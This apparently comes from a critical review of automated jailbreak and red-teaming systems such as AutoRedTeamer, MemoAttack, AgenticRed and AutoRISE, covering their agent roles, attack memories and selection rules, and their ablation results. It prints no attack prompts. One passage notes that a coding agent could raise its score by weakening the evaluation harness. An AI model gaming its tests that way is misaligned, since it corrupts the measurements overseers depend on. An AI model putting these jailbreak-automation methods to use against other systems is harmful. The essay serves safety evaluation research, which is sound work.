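On GPT-5.5, the recommended arrangement came first in all four settings, beating two separate roles by 5.0 to 11.3 points and the target in both roles by 2.4 to 10.6. Kang and colleagues write that the ordering from the main study carried over, but only the first-place result did. Using the target in both roles was clearly the worst choice in the main study, yet on GPT-5.5 it beat the baseline of two separate roles in three of the four settings. The penalty for self-proposal seems to depend on the model and might be small for some.

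The study also didn't test a separate critic with the target as proposer, so it can't show whether self-proposal is harmful in general or only when the session has just written out its own diagnosis. The paper doesn't state how many attempts were allowed per task or whether the researchers repeated any runs, so small differences deserve little weight. But the 17-point drop is large, and every agent in the main study showed a drop of some size. This is good evidence for keeping attack writing out of the target's session.

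### Whether more agents are better

The study's baseline uses three sessions (target, critic and attacker), the recommended arrangement uses two, and self-proposal uses one. The two-session arrangement performed best, so the study doesn't support adding agents. The results depended on which session did which job rather than on the number of sessions.

Counting agents is awkward. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines a single-agent system as one model instance controlling a single loop of perceiving, planning and acting. A multi-agent system has several model-backed agents that communicate through messages or shared memory. By that definition, AutoRedTeamer's "red teaming agent" is itself a multi-agent system, because each of its modules is a separately instructed model. People choose most of these divisions by hand, as Yuan and colleagues point out, and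 so build their own assumptions into them.

#### Removing one agent at a time

Developers usually justify dividing work between agents with an ablation. Mastermind, a multi-turn attack system, has an executor that writes the messages, a planner that chooses the strategy, and a controller that watches the conversation and revises the plan. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of these agents against GPT-5 with a limit of ten turns. The executor alone succeeded on 30% of goals, the executor and planner on 46%, and all three on 56%.

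Each addition also required more model calls, and the planner was a different model (DeepSeek V3) from the executor (Gemma 3 27B). When Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3 with Llama 3.3 70B in the full system, which also draws on a store of past strategies, the system's success rate against GPT-5 fell from about 65% to about 30%, no better than the executor alone. Much of the planner's contribution may come from DeepSeek V3's skill at planning, in which case DeepSeek V3 might do well as a lone attacker.

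An extra agent can also make a system less effective. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that uses a planner, a coder and an auditor to turn published attacks into working code. Removing the planner lowered attack success by 6.0, 14.4 and 7.2 points on the three attacks tested, and removing the auditor lowered it by 2.0, 16.4 and 5.2 points. But on one of the attacks, the system scored 94.0% with no planner and 46.0% with a weak one, presumably because the coder followed a bad plan.

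A larger team gives a more interesting result. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a researcher with four sub-agents to look for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex:

- The Hypothesizer commits to an explanation of why an attack should work, before anyone writes the attack.
- The Attack Designer writes the attack.
- The Reflector compares what happened with the explanation.
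- The Critic reviews the accumulated findings after every ten attempts, looking for gaps and for successes that exploit the scoring.

The order of the first two jobs stops the system from inventing an explanation after it sees the result. Mao and colleagues removed the Critic while keeping the cap of 100 attempts. In one setting on the AgentHazard benchmark, the success rate during the search fell slightly, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but the rate on held-out tasks, where the system got one try each with no feedback, fell by 17.78 points. Across three target models in Claude Code, the average on held-out AgentHazard tasks fell from 77.41% to 64.07%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, with Codex as the agent, the average was 20.24% with or without the Critic.

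Extra computation is a less likely explanation here because the Critic runs once for every ten rounds of the other agents' work. However, Mao and colleagues did not equalise the number of model calls. The finding also means that a developer who looks only at success during the search could discard a useful agent.

All these ablations share a weakness. Removing the Critic also removes the review, which the researcher could perhaps have done itself by stopping every ten attempts to go over the findings. The role study is more informative on this point because every arrangement includes both proposal and criticism, and only the session doing them changes.

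#### Comparisons at equal budget

A larger team of agents usually makes more model calls, and more calls raise the attack success rate even if a single agent makes them all. A fair comparison would give a single agent as much computation as the team. No published study appears to have done this for red teaming.

The closest comparison is in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which tests an adaptive attacking agent against PAIR on cyber-misuse goals. With 256 queries to the target per goal, the agent succeeded on 84% of goals and PAIR on 54%. To reach 50%, the agent needed 30 queries and PAIR needed 131. The agent chooses how and when to intervene in the target's work, while PAIR follows a fixed procedure, so the test compares whole methods rather than team sizes. It also equalises only the number of queries to the target. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests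 personal agents, states that its comparison with two rival methods equalises neither the effort of generating attacks nor the number of calls to the target.

Research on automated hacking gives mixed evidence on whether teams of agents outperform single agents. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a team built on GPT-5 had success rates 0.28 to 0.40 higher than a single agent across five kinds of security challenge, but it's unclear from the reported comparison whether the two had equal budgets. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) ranks frameworks for automated penetration testing, and three single-agent frameworks finished in the top six.

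Outside security, Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that take several steps to answer, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning (37.0% for debate and 29.0% for the single agent). Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent's context grows too long or noisy for it to use well. An attacker could reach that point after many failed attempts in a search.

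Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, none of which involves red teaming, using matched computation. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent's accuracy was above about 45%. In red teaming, trying many unrelated attacks divides easily among agents, but revising one attack in response to each refusal is sequential, and splitting that work between agents means passing on the context at every step.

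A direct comparison of a single attacker with a team of agents would use the same model for every role and the same goals throughout. It would count the tokens used by the attacker, critic, planner and judge as well as the queries to the target, and have the single attacker do every job the team does. It should also score both designs on held-out goals, because without them the Critic in *Agent Hacks Agents* would have appeared to add almost nothing.

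## Memory and the choice of the next attack

After each failure, an attacking system has to decide what to try next. PAIR uses only the current conversation, whereas a system with an attack memory can also use results from earlier goals. In AutoRedTeamer, a language model called the Strategy Designer reads this memory and picks the next attack.

### AutoRedTeamer's three stores

Zhou and colleagues divide the memory into three parts:

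- The long-term memory holds earlier test cases and the attacks that the system chose for each.
- The attack metrics hold running figures for every attack: how often the system has used it, how often it succeeded and how many queries it cost.
- The short-term memory holds the path of the current case, meaning the attacks that the system has already applied to it.

The sequence of earlier attacks matters because each attack modifies the text produced by the previous one. If a role-play rewrite has failed, the next attack alters the rewritten text, not the original request. The Strategy Designer therefore chooses what to add to a partly disguised prompt, and an attack that works well alone may work badly on such a prompt.

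For a new case, the system uses embeddings to find similar earlier cases and the attacks that succeeded on them. It also calculates success rates for sequences of attacks. The Strategy Designer then receives the case, the available attacks and their properties, the attacks that have already failed on this case, and the relevant success rates for sequences. Its instructions have no separate place for the similar cases, so these presumably affect the choice through the sequence success rates. The Strategy Designer chooses one attack and explains why. After the target answers, the system stores the evaluator's verdict in memory.

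AutoRedTeamer records failures as well as successes because it needs both to calculate a success rate. But twelve attacks can form 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples without repeats, so a run on 240 goals will try most combinations rarely or never, leaving little data on how well they work. Zhou and colleagues retested the best combinations separately because a rate learned during the run might not hold for all goals. The evaluator's mistakes also accumulate, because wrongly recording a success raises the attack's measured success rate and makes the system more likely to choose it again.

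### Choosing between success, cost and exploration

Suppose the memory contains three attacks. Attack A succeeded in 6 of 10 uses, at 2 queries per use. Attack B succeeded in 9 of 12, at 15 queries per use. Attack C was used once, with 3 queries, and failed. These numbers are invented, but any system with a memory has to make this kind of choice about which attack to use next.

Choosing by success rate favors B, while choosing by successes per query favors A. Both rules would ignore C from now on, although one failure says very little about it. UCB1, a standard rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, corrects for this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. If attack i has succeeded s_i times in n_i uses, and n is the total number of uses of all attacks, then

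score_i = s_i/n_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

The bonus shrinks as an attack gathers more trials. Here n is 10 + 12 + 1 = 23.

| Attack | Success rate | Successes per query | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.60** | 0.60/2 = **0.30** | 0.60 + 0.79 = 1.39 |
| B | **0.75** | 0.75/15 = **0.05** | 0.75 + 0.72 = 1.47 |
| C | **0.00** | 0/3 = **0.00** | 0.00 + 2.50 = 2.50 |

UCB1 picks C. If C fails twice more, its score drops to 1.46 and the rule returns to B. UCB1 does not account for cost, so someone paying for queries would have to add it to the rule.

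AutoRedTeamer lets a model choose the next attack instead of using a fixed formula like this. The Strategy Designer's instructions mention success rate, cost, the remaining budget and the number of attempts, but leave the model to weigh them. They favour exploration, since the model should prefer attacks with fewer than ten attempts, even over the attack with the best record so far. In the example, this rule favours C. With twelve attacks, following the rule literally would take 120 uses to give each attack its ten trials.

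A model can base its choice of attack on the text of the test case, while UCB1 uses only the totals. For instance, the model may pick an encoding attack for a request with one or two sensitive words. But nobody can predict its choices or check that it explores as much as its instructions require. The written justification helps a reader follow the choice, but it doesn't prove that the model chose for that reason.

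### The ablation on GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues used HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the target, to test how the memory and the choice of attack affect the system's performance. One version of the system chose attacks without the record of earlier successful combinations, and another chose them at random. The table compares their scores with those of four attacks used alone against the same target.

| Method | Attack success rate | Queries per case |
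|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 0.69 | 16 |
| AutoRedTeamer without memory | 0.43 | 24 |
| AutoRedTeamer with random choice | 0.12 | 20 |
| PAIR alone | 0.53 | 27 |
| An encoding attack alone | 0.39 | not given |
| A jailbreak prompt written by an expert, alone | 0.37 | not given |
| Few-shot examples alone | 0.03 | not given |

Removing the memory lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, or about 62 of the 240 goals, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance. It also raised the average number of tokens per case from 19,000 to 26,000. Some of that increase probably comes from the lower success rate, since a case needs more attacks when the early ones fail.

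The result is less impressive when compared with single attacks. Without its memory, AutoRedTeamer did worse than PAIR alone, even though PAIR is one of the attacks in its library, so part of the gain from memory only made up for that shortfall. The whole system scored 16 points higher than running PAIR on every goal and used 11 fewer queries per case.

Random choice did worse than three of the four single attacks. One random pick from the library of twelve attacks should succeed about 11% of the time even if the eight attacks missing from the table never work, because (0.53 + 0.39 + 0.37 + 0.03)/12 = 0.11. The random version reached only 12% despite averaging 20 queries per case. The most likely explanation is that attacks interfere with each other when the system stacks them regardless of whether they are compatible, for example by paraphrasing text that an earlier attack has encoded.

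The random version's result shows that choosing badly is very harmful. Zhou and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that choosing well requires a language model's knowledge and reasoning. But a rule such as UCB1, using the same records, might avoid most of the bad combinations after a few dozen cases. The researchers tested neither such a rule nor a version that always picks the combination with the best record.

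### One fixed pair against the whole system

The best evidence on that last alternative comes from the same paper. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations from AutoRedTeamer's memory after a run against Llama 3.1 70B and applied each one to HarmBench by itself. One fixed pair, the expert-written prompt followed by the encoding attack, had a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the whole system. Both attacks came from published work and were in the library from the start.

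On these numbers, choosing a different attack for each case did no better than using one good pair throughout. But the comparison favors the pair, because Zhou and colleagues picked it as the best of ten combinations after scoring them on the same benchmark, so luck somewhat inflates its score. AutoRedTeamer's 0.82 also includes the early cases, when its memory was still empty.

The one-point difference is not meaningful, because the paper's figures for a single attack vary by more than that. The paper reports success rates of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40 for the encoding attack alone against this target, and in one place it gives the full system's rate as 0.86.

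AutoRedTeamer's search found the pair, so the memory may be more useful for finding a good combination than for choosing attacks case by case afterwards. A developer could run the system once, keep the best pair and apply it cheaply to thousands of goals. That would work only while the target stayed the same. The expert-written prompt alone, for example, succeeded on 63% of goals against Llama 3.1 70B, 37% against GPT-4o and 14% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To measure what case-by-case choice adds, a researcher could pick the best pair using half of the goals, then compare it with the full system on the other half.

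Zhou and colleagues also show that the Strategy Designer used human-written jailbreaks and few-shot examples more in the last tenth of the goals than in the first. The few-shot method often came first in a sequence, and the model rarely chose the same attack twice in a row. The memory clearly affected which attacks the model chose, but this does not show that the later choices were better.

### What other systems remember

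AutoRedTeamer's memory records how attacks performed. Other systems store attack prompts, descriptions of tactics or advice on wording. What a system stores determines which decisions its memory can help with.

#### A grid of prompts: Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) treats the search for attacks as a quality-diversity problem, where the goal is a set of solutions that are all effective but differ from one another. Its memory is a grid with risk categories, such as criminal planning or cybercrime, on one axis and attack styles, such as emotional manipulation, on the other. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

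*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a procedure in which each step samples a prompt from the grid and a cell for the new prompt to fill. A language model rewrites the old prompt to fit the new cell. Another model then compares the new prompt with the one already in that cell and keeps the better one. The method relies on the fact that a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for cybercrime.

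An empty cell in a grid like this shows a combination that nobody has tested. The grid is less useful for choosing an attack for a particular goal, because it stores winning prompts without their failure rates. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that allowing only one prompt per cell restricts diversity, and that the pairwise comparisons are slow and make little use of scores.

*Ruby Teaming* (Han, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) added a memory of earlier prompts as a third dimension of the grid, so the model that rewrites a prompt can see how it developed rather than only its latest version. This is the closest thing to a memory ablation for Rainbow Teaming. With the memory, the finished archive had a success rate of 74%, reported as 20% higher than the baseline. That puts the baseline at 54% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 62% if it means a relative increase. Diversity rose less, by 6%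 on an index of how evenly the prompts are spread over categories and by 3% on another that reflects the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories.

#### Strategies filed by the target's reply: AutoDAN-Turbo

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any added text that raises the score a judge gives the target's reply. The system builds its strategy library in a warm-up stage, during which the attacker tries each request without any strategies and logs every prompt, reply and score. The system then draws pairs of records from the log. If the second scored higher than the first, another model compares the two prompts, names the strategy that might explain the improvement and writes a short definition.

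The system stores this strategy in the library with the embedding of R_i, the weaker of the two replies, as its key. During an attack, it embeds the target's latest reply and finds the 2k entries with the most similar keys. It then passes the k entries with the largest score gains to the attacker. If it finds only strategies that have worked poorly, it tells the attacker to avoid them and devise a new one.

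AutoRedTeamer searches for past cases with similar requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo searches for those with similar replies from the target, which is closer to finding what got past this kind of refusal before. However, the evidence behind each AutoDAN-Turbo entry is weak, because a single pair of scores is enough to create a strategy. The rise in score may be luck, or, if the two records concern different requests, the second request may have been easier.

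Liu and colleagues also added seven human-designed strategies to the library, which raised the success rate against a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. That gain comes from the added strategies, so it isn't evidence that remembering earlier attempts helps.

#### Tactics for every goal, wording for one: GALA

GALA, a system for multi-turn attacks presented in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), starts with six tactics. After a success, the attacker looks for new tactics in the conversation and updates a guide to which tactics suit which kinds of goal. It can use this guide for all later goals. After a failure, the attacker works out which phrases triggered the refusal and suggests better wording, but it uses these suggestions only when it retries the same goal.

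Chen and colleagues keep the two kinds of lesson separate because they expect tactics to carry over between goals but think wording that suits one goal may mislead the attacker on another. They tested both kinds of learning on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The success rate was 80% with no learning, 83% with either kind alone and 87% with both.

These gains are small. The tests used 100 goals, so each percentage point is one goal, and a difference of three or seven goals could easily be luck. The version without learning also left less room for improvement than AutoRedTeamer's did. ASPIRE's strategy memory brought a gain of similar size.

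GALA's memory also depends on the attacker's own classification of each trial as a success or failure. A separate GPT-4 judge scores the results only at the end. The two sometimes disagree, so the guide can contain tactics from trials that the judge would score as failures. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attacker, Qwen2.5 72B, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell from 87% to 51%. They attribute part of the fall to the weaker model misreading the target's replies, for instance by mistaking partial compliance for a refusal.

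#### Entries on probation: MemoAttack

Most of these memories only grow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that weak and outdated entries then crowd out the useful ones. Their system, MemoAttack, treats each new entry as a candidate, makes it active if it proves useful, and retires it when its results decline. The system occasionally tries retired entries and can bring one back, or eliminate it if it keeps failing.

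To fill the memory, MemoAttack first attacks without one until it has succeeded on 50 goals. From these it keeps the rewrites that made a substantial difference. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a rewrite raises the score from s to s′, its progress is

(s′ − s)/(1 − s)

or the share of the remaining distance that it covered. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.3/0.6, or 50%. MemoAttack keeps rewrites that reach at least 15% and belong to a goal on which it eventually succeeded. A language model then turns them into general strategies.

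MemoAttack ranks its entries with an explicit rule based on Thompson sampling. For each entry, the system draws a random success rate from the range supported by the evidence, then favors the entries with the highest draws. An entry with few trials has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be chosen. In the invented example above, with no prior preference between the attacks, Thompson sampling would choose B about 71% of the time, A about 21% and C about 8%. UCB1 would choose C every time until C's bonus had shrunk.

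Zhang and colleagues make two draws for each entry, one for partial progress and one for final success, because some attacks get past a refusal without getting a full answer. The ranking is

U = 0.55 × progress draw + 0.45 × success draw + context bonus − penalty if retired

The context bonus is higher for entries that resemble the current goal or have done well recently, and lower for entries the system has just used. The attacker receives the highest-ranked entries. It can combine them and must report which ones it used.

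The ablation covered 150 goals from AdvBench with Qwen3.5 as the target and at most 80 attempts per goal.

| Version | Success rate | Mean attempts on successful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full MemoAttack | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No new or altered entries | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No changes of status | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Random choice from memory | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

The full system and the version without memory had different outcomes on 36 goals, and in 34 of those the full system succeeded where the other failed. Random choice did much less damage in MemoAttack than in AutoRedTeamer, and may have been slightly better than having no memory. MemoAttack's attacker is given a description of each entry and can adapt it to the prompt, whereas AutoRedTeamer applies whatever code it has picked. This difference probably protects MemoAttack from the worst combinations.

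Turning off status changes reduced MemoAttack's performance by 11.3 points, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing retirement, because the change also removed the probation of new entries. In a log covering 232 goals, MemoAttack promoted 80 candidates, rejected 354 and retired only 42 entries, some of which had never been active. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rejecting bad candidates. The target also stayed the same throughout, so no attack could stop working because a developer had fixed the weakness it exploited. A better test of retirement would update the target halfway through the run.

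A memory can narrow a search considerably. In the same log, one fictional role-play and the variations MemoAttack derived from it accounted for 169 of the 294 successes credited to entries. Reusing an active entry succeeded immediately 28% of the time, compared with 14% for altering one and 10% for inventing one. If success rate were the only goal, there would be good reason to stop inventing attacks, but developers most need to hear about new ones.

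### Why the order of the goals matters

Without a shared memory, each goal is a separate trial, and the order of the goals doesn't affect the expected success rate. A shared memory makes the chance of success on goal i depend on what the system learned from goals 1 to i − 1. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 40% of goals until it discovers a strong combination and on 80% afterwards. Over the same 240 goals against the same target, it will score 76% if it makes the discovery after 24 goals and 60% if it makes it after 120.

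Over a sequence of 400 goals, MemoAttack needed an average of 17.3 attempts per goal in the first half and 11.0 in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing memory, which is plausible, but they ran the goals in only one order, and the later ones may have been easier. The initial stage took another 1,145 attempts. Including these raises the average over all 400 goals from 14.2 attempts per goal to 17.0.

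Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, tested the effect of order more directly. Their system attacks agents that write and run code. It stores only its successes, each with the risk scenario, a description of the risk, the full sequence of steps and the attacker's reflections. To find useful examples for a new case, it scores each entry as

similarity of scenario + similarity of description − 0.02 × number of steps

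and retrieves the three highest. The last term favors short attacks. A memory of this kind can supply good examples, but it can't tell an attack that worked 9 times in 12 from one that worked 9 times in 90.

The experiment used 810 test cases, 30 for each of 27 scenarios. The targets were OpenCodeInterpreter and an agent built on the ReAct framework. In one run, the system worked through the scenarios in turn and could recall successes only from the current scenario. In another, Guo and colleagues shuffled all 810 cases and let the system recall successes from any scenario. They then repeated the shuffled run without the memory.

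| Run | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time, separate memories | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Shuffled, shared memory | 70.3% | 77.8% |
| Shuffled, no memory | 61.2% | 68.0% |

The memory raised the success rate by 9.0 points against OpenCodeInterpreter and 9.8 against the ReAct agent. Shuffling the cases lowered the rate by 2.2 points for one target and raised it by 1.9 for the other, and Guo and colleagues conclude that order has little effect. This seems right for the total over 810 cases. But they tried only one shuffled order, and the shuffled run also changed which successes the system could recall, so an effect of order could have cancelled out an effect of the larger memory.

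Order also matters less on this benchmark because each scenario has 30 similar cases, so the system soon finds a relevant success whatever the order. When Guo and colleagues loaded 36 successful attacks into the memory before the start, the success rate was 70.9%, slightly below the 72.5% for starting with an empty memory. Order could matter more on a benchmark with only a few cases of each kind, or for a system such as AutoRedTeamer, whose early results influence which attacks it tries again.

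The order of the goals also affects how reliable a measured success rate is. The usual margin of error assumes that trials are independent, but one lucky discovery stored in memory can raise the chance of success on every later goal, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives. Running the same goals in ten random orders, starting with an empty memory each time, would show how much the success rate varies.

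## Adding new attacks: research papers and program search

A memory helps a system choose among the attacks it already has. But developers keep fixing the weaknesses that published attacks exploit, so a fixed library becomes less effective with each new model. AutoRedTeamer adds new attacks to its library from research papers. AgenticRed and a later system, AutoRISE, let a language model rewrite the attack program.

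### From a research paper to working code

AutoRedTeamer's strategy proposer searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for abstracts of jailbreaking papers from the past year and drops those that score too low for novelty and reported performance. It then implements attacks from the remaining papers in Python and revises any that succeed on fewer than 30% of a small set of HarmBench goals.

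The proposer drafts proposals before it writes any code. Some adapt a published black-box attack, and others combine principles from several papers. Each proposal states which weakness the attack exploits, why it should work, how to build it and how to validate it.

Reported performance is a doubtful guide to which papers are worth using, since an attack can have a high success rate because it was tested on a weak model. The 30% test checks whether the code works as an attack, but not whether it does what the paper describes.

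*Jailbreak Foundry* provides the best evidence that models can turn papers into faithful code. Its planner, coder and auditor rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, and the researchers ran each one under settings matched to the original paper's. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that figure, and the average gap regardless of direction was 5.7 points. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published result to 20 points above it. The 0.26-point average is also biased slightly upward, because attacks that fell more than ten points short got another round of repairs, while those that overshot did not.

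The system could consult the original authors' code for 22 of the 30 attacks. It also used newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote AutoRedTeamer's attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a strategy proposer could do today than of the accuracy of AutoRedTeamer's library.

### What the proposer added to AutoRedTeamer

Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of the library against Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows each version's success rate as a number of goals, assuming the usual total of 240.

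| Attack library | Success rate | Goals, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Full library | 0.82 | 197 |
| Agent-proposed attacks only | 0.78 | 187 |
| Human attacks only | 0.75 | 180 |

The paragraph that discusses these results gives 0.86 for the full library instead of 0.82. The 0.82 figure is probably right, because it matches the paper's main results. If 0.86 were right, the proposer's contribution would be 11 points rather than 7.

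The agent-proposed attacks scored slightly higher than the human ones, by about seven goals, but this doesn't show that they are better attacks. The difference could easily be luck, and the agent's library was larger. It held eight attacks according to the paper's main text, or thirteen according to its appendix, compared with four written by people.

Most of the added attacks were rewriting styles, such as technical jargon or an uncommon dialect, and others came straight from published papers. Zhou and colleagues call only two of them novel, one based on cultural references and one on reasoning puzzles. The cultural-reference attack alone succeeded on 48% of goals, compared with 40% for the human-designed encoding attack, 60% for PAIR and 63% for the expert-written prompt. They give no separate rate for the reasoning-puzzle attack. The best combination in AutoRedTeamer's memory paired two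 of the original human-designed attacks.

### AgenticRed: breeding whole programs

AutoRedTeamer's proposer can add attacks, but it can't change the rest of the system, which people designed. AgenticRed, released in January 2026, searches over entire attacking programs, including how a program generates prompts, how it uses the judge's scores and when it stops. GPT-5 writes the programs, which use a weaker attacker model, such as Mixtral 8x7B, to carry out the attacks.

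The search starts from an archive of two human-written systems and their success rates. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own attempts. The other system is based on Adversarial Reasoning, a published method that repeatedly ranks and refines the reasoning that guides the attacker. Yuan and colleagues changed the method to use the judge's confidence as its signal, so their version needs no access to the target's weights.

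In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three candidate programs. AgenticRed tries each on 16 goals and sends any error messages back to GPT-5 so it can fix the program. AgenticRed keeps the candidate with the highest success rate, tests it on 50 goals and adds it to the archive for the next generation to build on. It also passes on records of failed and successful prompts. Later programs check the failed prompts to avoid repeating them. When the search rewards variety, it gives new attacks credit for differing from the successful prompts.

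Testing candidates on 16 goals is a rough way to choose between them. If one candidate would succeed on 90% of all possible goals and another on 80%, the weaker one would still score higher on 16 random goals about one time in seven. Selection still seems to help, since writing only one candidate per generation lowered the best score by 6%. But that version also tried a third as many programs, which may explain some of the loss.

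Within six generations, AgenticRed found a program that succeeded on 96% of goals against Llama 2 7B, according to HarmBench's judge. The better of the two starting systems succeeded on about 50%.

Two changes to the set-up stopped most of this progress. When Yuan and colleagues removed the Adversarial Reasoning system from the archive, the search made no progress after the second generation. GPT-5 still had the tools to rebuild the missing system, and by the second generation it had written something similar, but its programs relied heavily on rewording prompts at first and turned out less robust. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, it barely improved on the archive. Its programs lacked the starting prompts that GPT-5 had borrowed from earlier research.

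An early trial that started from general reasoning systems and used GPT-3.5 as the designer did even worse, with no program scoring above 2%. The programs could not query the target or the judge, so the failure can't be attributed to the weak designer alone.

The programs that AgenticRed produced also resembled each other. Over ten generations of the search against Llama 2, the designer used attack templates ten times, genetic operators (which mix and mutate existing prompts) ten times, and refusal suppression eight times. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse, a model's tendency to keep returning to a few similar answers. They suggest that the designing models converge on the same designs because they learned from the same research literature. More generations of the same search might then add little variety, even if the success rate keeps rising.

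### AutoRISE: a coding agent and a fixed test

AutoRISE (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft, *AUTORISE*, April 2026) improves one program through many small edits instead of breeding a population. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, makes the edits. It may change only the file that holds the attack techniques, the share of attempts each one gets and the logic that matches them to targets. The evaluation harness, the code that calls the targets and judges and computes the score, is off-limits because the agent could otherwise raise its score by weakening the test.

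Each test run lasts five minutes. The agent reads the results, including the judges' reasons for each verdict, and forms a hypothesis about what went wrong. It then edits the file and runs it again. An edit stays if the score rises, and otherwise the agent undoes it. The agent also keeps a notebook of what it has tried. The score is

S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

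where every term runs from 0 to 1. Diversity measures how much the prompts in one run differ from each other, and novelty is the share that differ from those in the last three runs. The coverage terms reward success across eight kinds of harm and across all the targets. A ten-point rise in the success rate is worth as much as a sixty-point rise in diversity, so the agent has a reason to vary its attacks but a stronger one to repeat what works. An attempt counts as a success if at least two of three judges, from different companies, agree.

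Gautam and colleagues ran two searches. AutoRISE-Standard attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 3 for 36 cycles, and AutoRISE-Frontier attacked two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, for 150. Together the searches took 15.4 hours and cost $116, more than half of which paid for the judges. The researchers then made a fixed benchmark from 200 successful prompts from each search and tested both benchmarks on eleven models. The table compares their success rates with those of JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight rival prompt sets, on the five models that neither search had attacked.

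| Held-out model | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE-Standard | AutoRISE-Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Mean | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The main result is AutoRISE-Standard's 17.0-point lead over JBDistill-Bench. The lead falls to 8.5 points without GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model that the search had attacked. AutoRISE-Frontier has a lower mean score, but its result is more convincing because it scored above 40% on models from three companies whose products it had never attacked.

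Several of the prompt sets compared with AutoRISE, including HarmBench, consist largely of plain harmful requests with no attack applied, whereas every AutoRISE prompt had already succeeded at least once. JBDistill-Bench is a fairer comparison because its prompts were also selected from existing attacks for their strength. The newer version of AutoDAN-Turbo, which does adapt to each target, was run for only 2 rounds per prompt instead of the 150 in its original paper because the full run would have cost too much.

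AutoRISE-Frontier's attack success rate was 10.8 points higher than JBDistill-Bench's on GPT-5.4 and 16.2 points higher on o4-mini. The search had used both models as targets, so these gains measure how well it adapted to them. On GPT-5.2, the only frontier model held out of the search, AutoRISE-Frontier reached 8.5%, while the best rival set reached 1.4%.

#### Does writing code help?

Gautam and colleagues then limited what the agent could edit. They ran three 30-cycle searches against GPT-4.1, each starting from the same file. In the first, the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also write new techniques as plain-language templates. In the third, it could rewrite anything in the file. The searches' average success rates from cycle 18 onwards were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively.

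They attribute the differences to the freedom to write code, but the third agent also used knowledge from the main searches to add five techniques in its second cycle, when its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The first agent was allowed to use such knowledge too, but it couldn't write a technique into the file. The experiment shows that code is a useful way to apply good ideas, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would have found those ideas on its own within 30 cycles. The best single cycles were also close, at 83% for the template writer and 85% for the unrestricted agent.

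The scores are noisy. In the first cycle of these searches, all three agents used the same unedited file against the same target, yet it scored 17%, 30% and 21%. AutoRISE compares each cycle with the one before, so it will sometimes keep a useless edit that scored well by chance, or discard a good one.

### Do these systems invent attacks?

If automated systems can only rearrange published methods, they will miss weaknesses that no published method exploits, and developers will still need people to look for those. Yuan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues both describe their systems as going beyond recombination, but their published evidence mostly suggests that the systems recombine existing methods.

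GPT-5 used strategies that were missing from the archive, but it recalled them from its training rather than inventing them. Yuan and colleagues call these strategies "emergent" and say GPT-5 wasn't recombining parts of the archive, but they also trace the strategies to earlier papers. Such recall is useful in an attacker, and it explains why the weaker designer did so badly.

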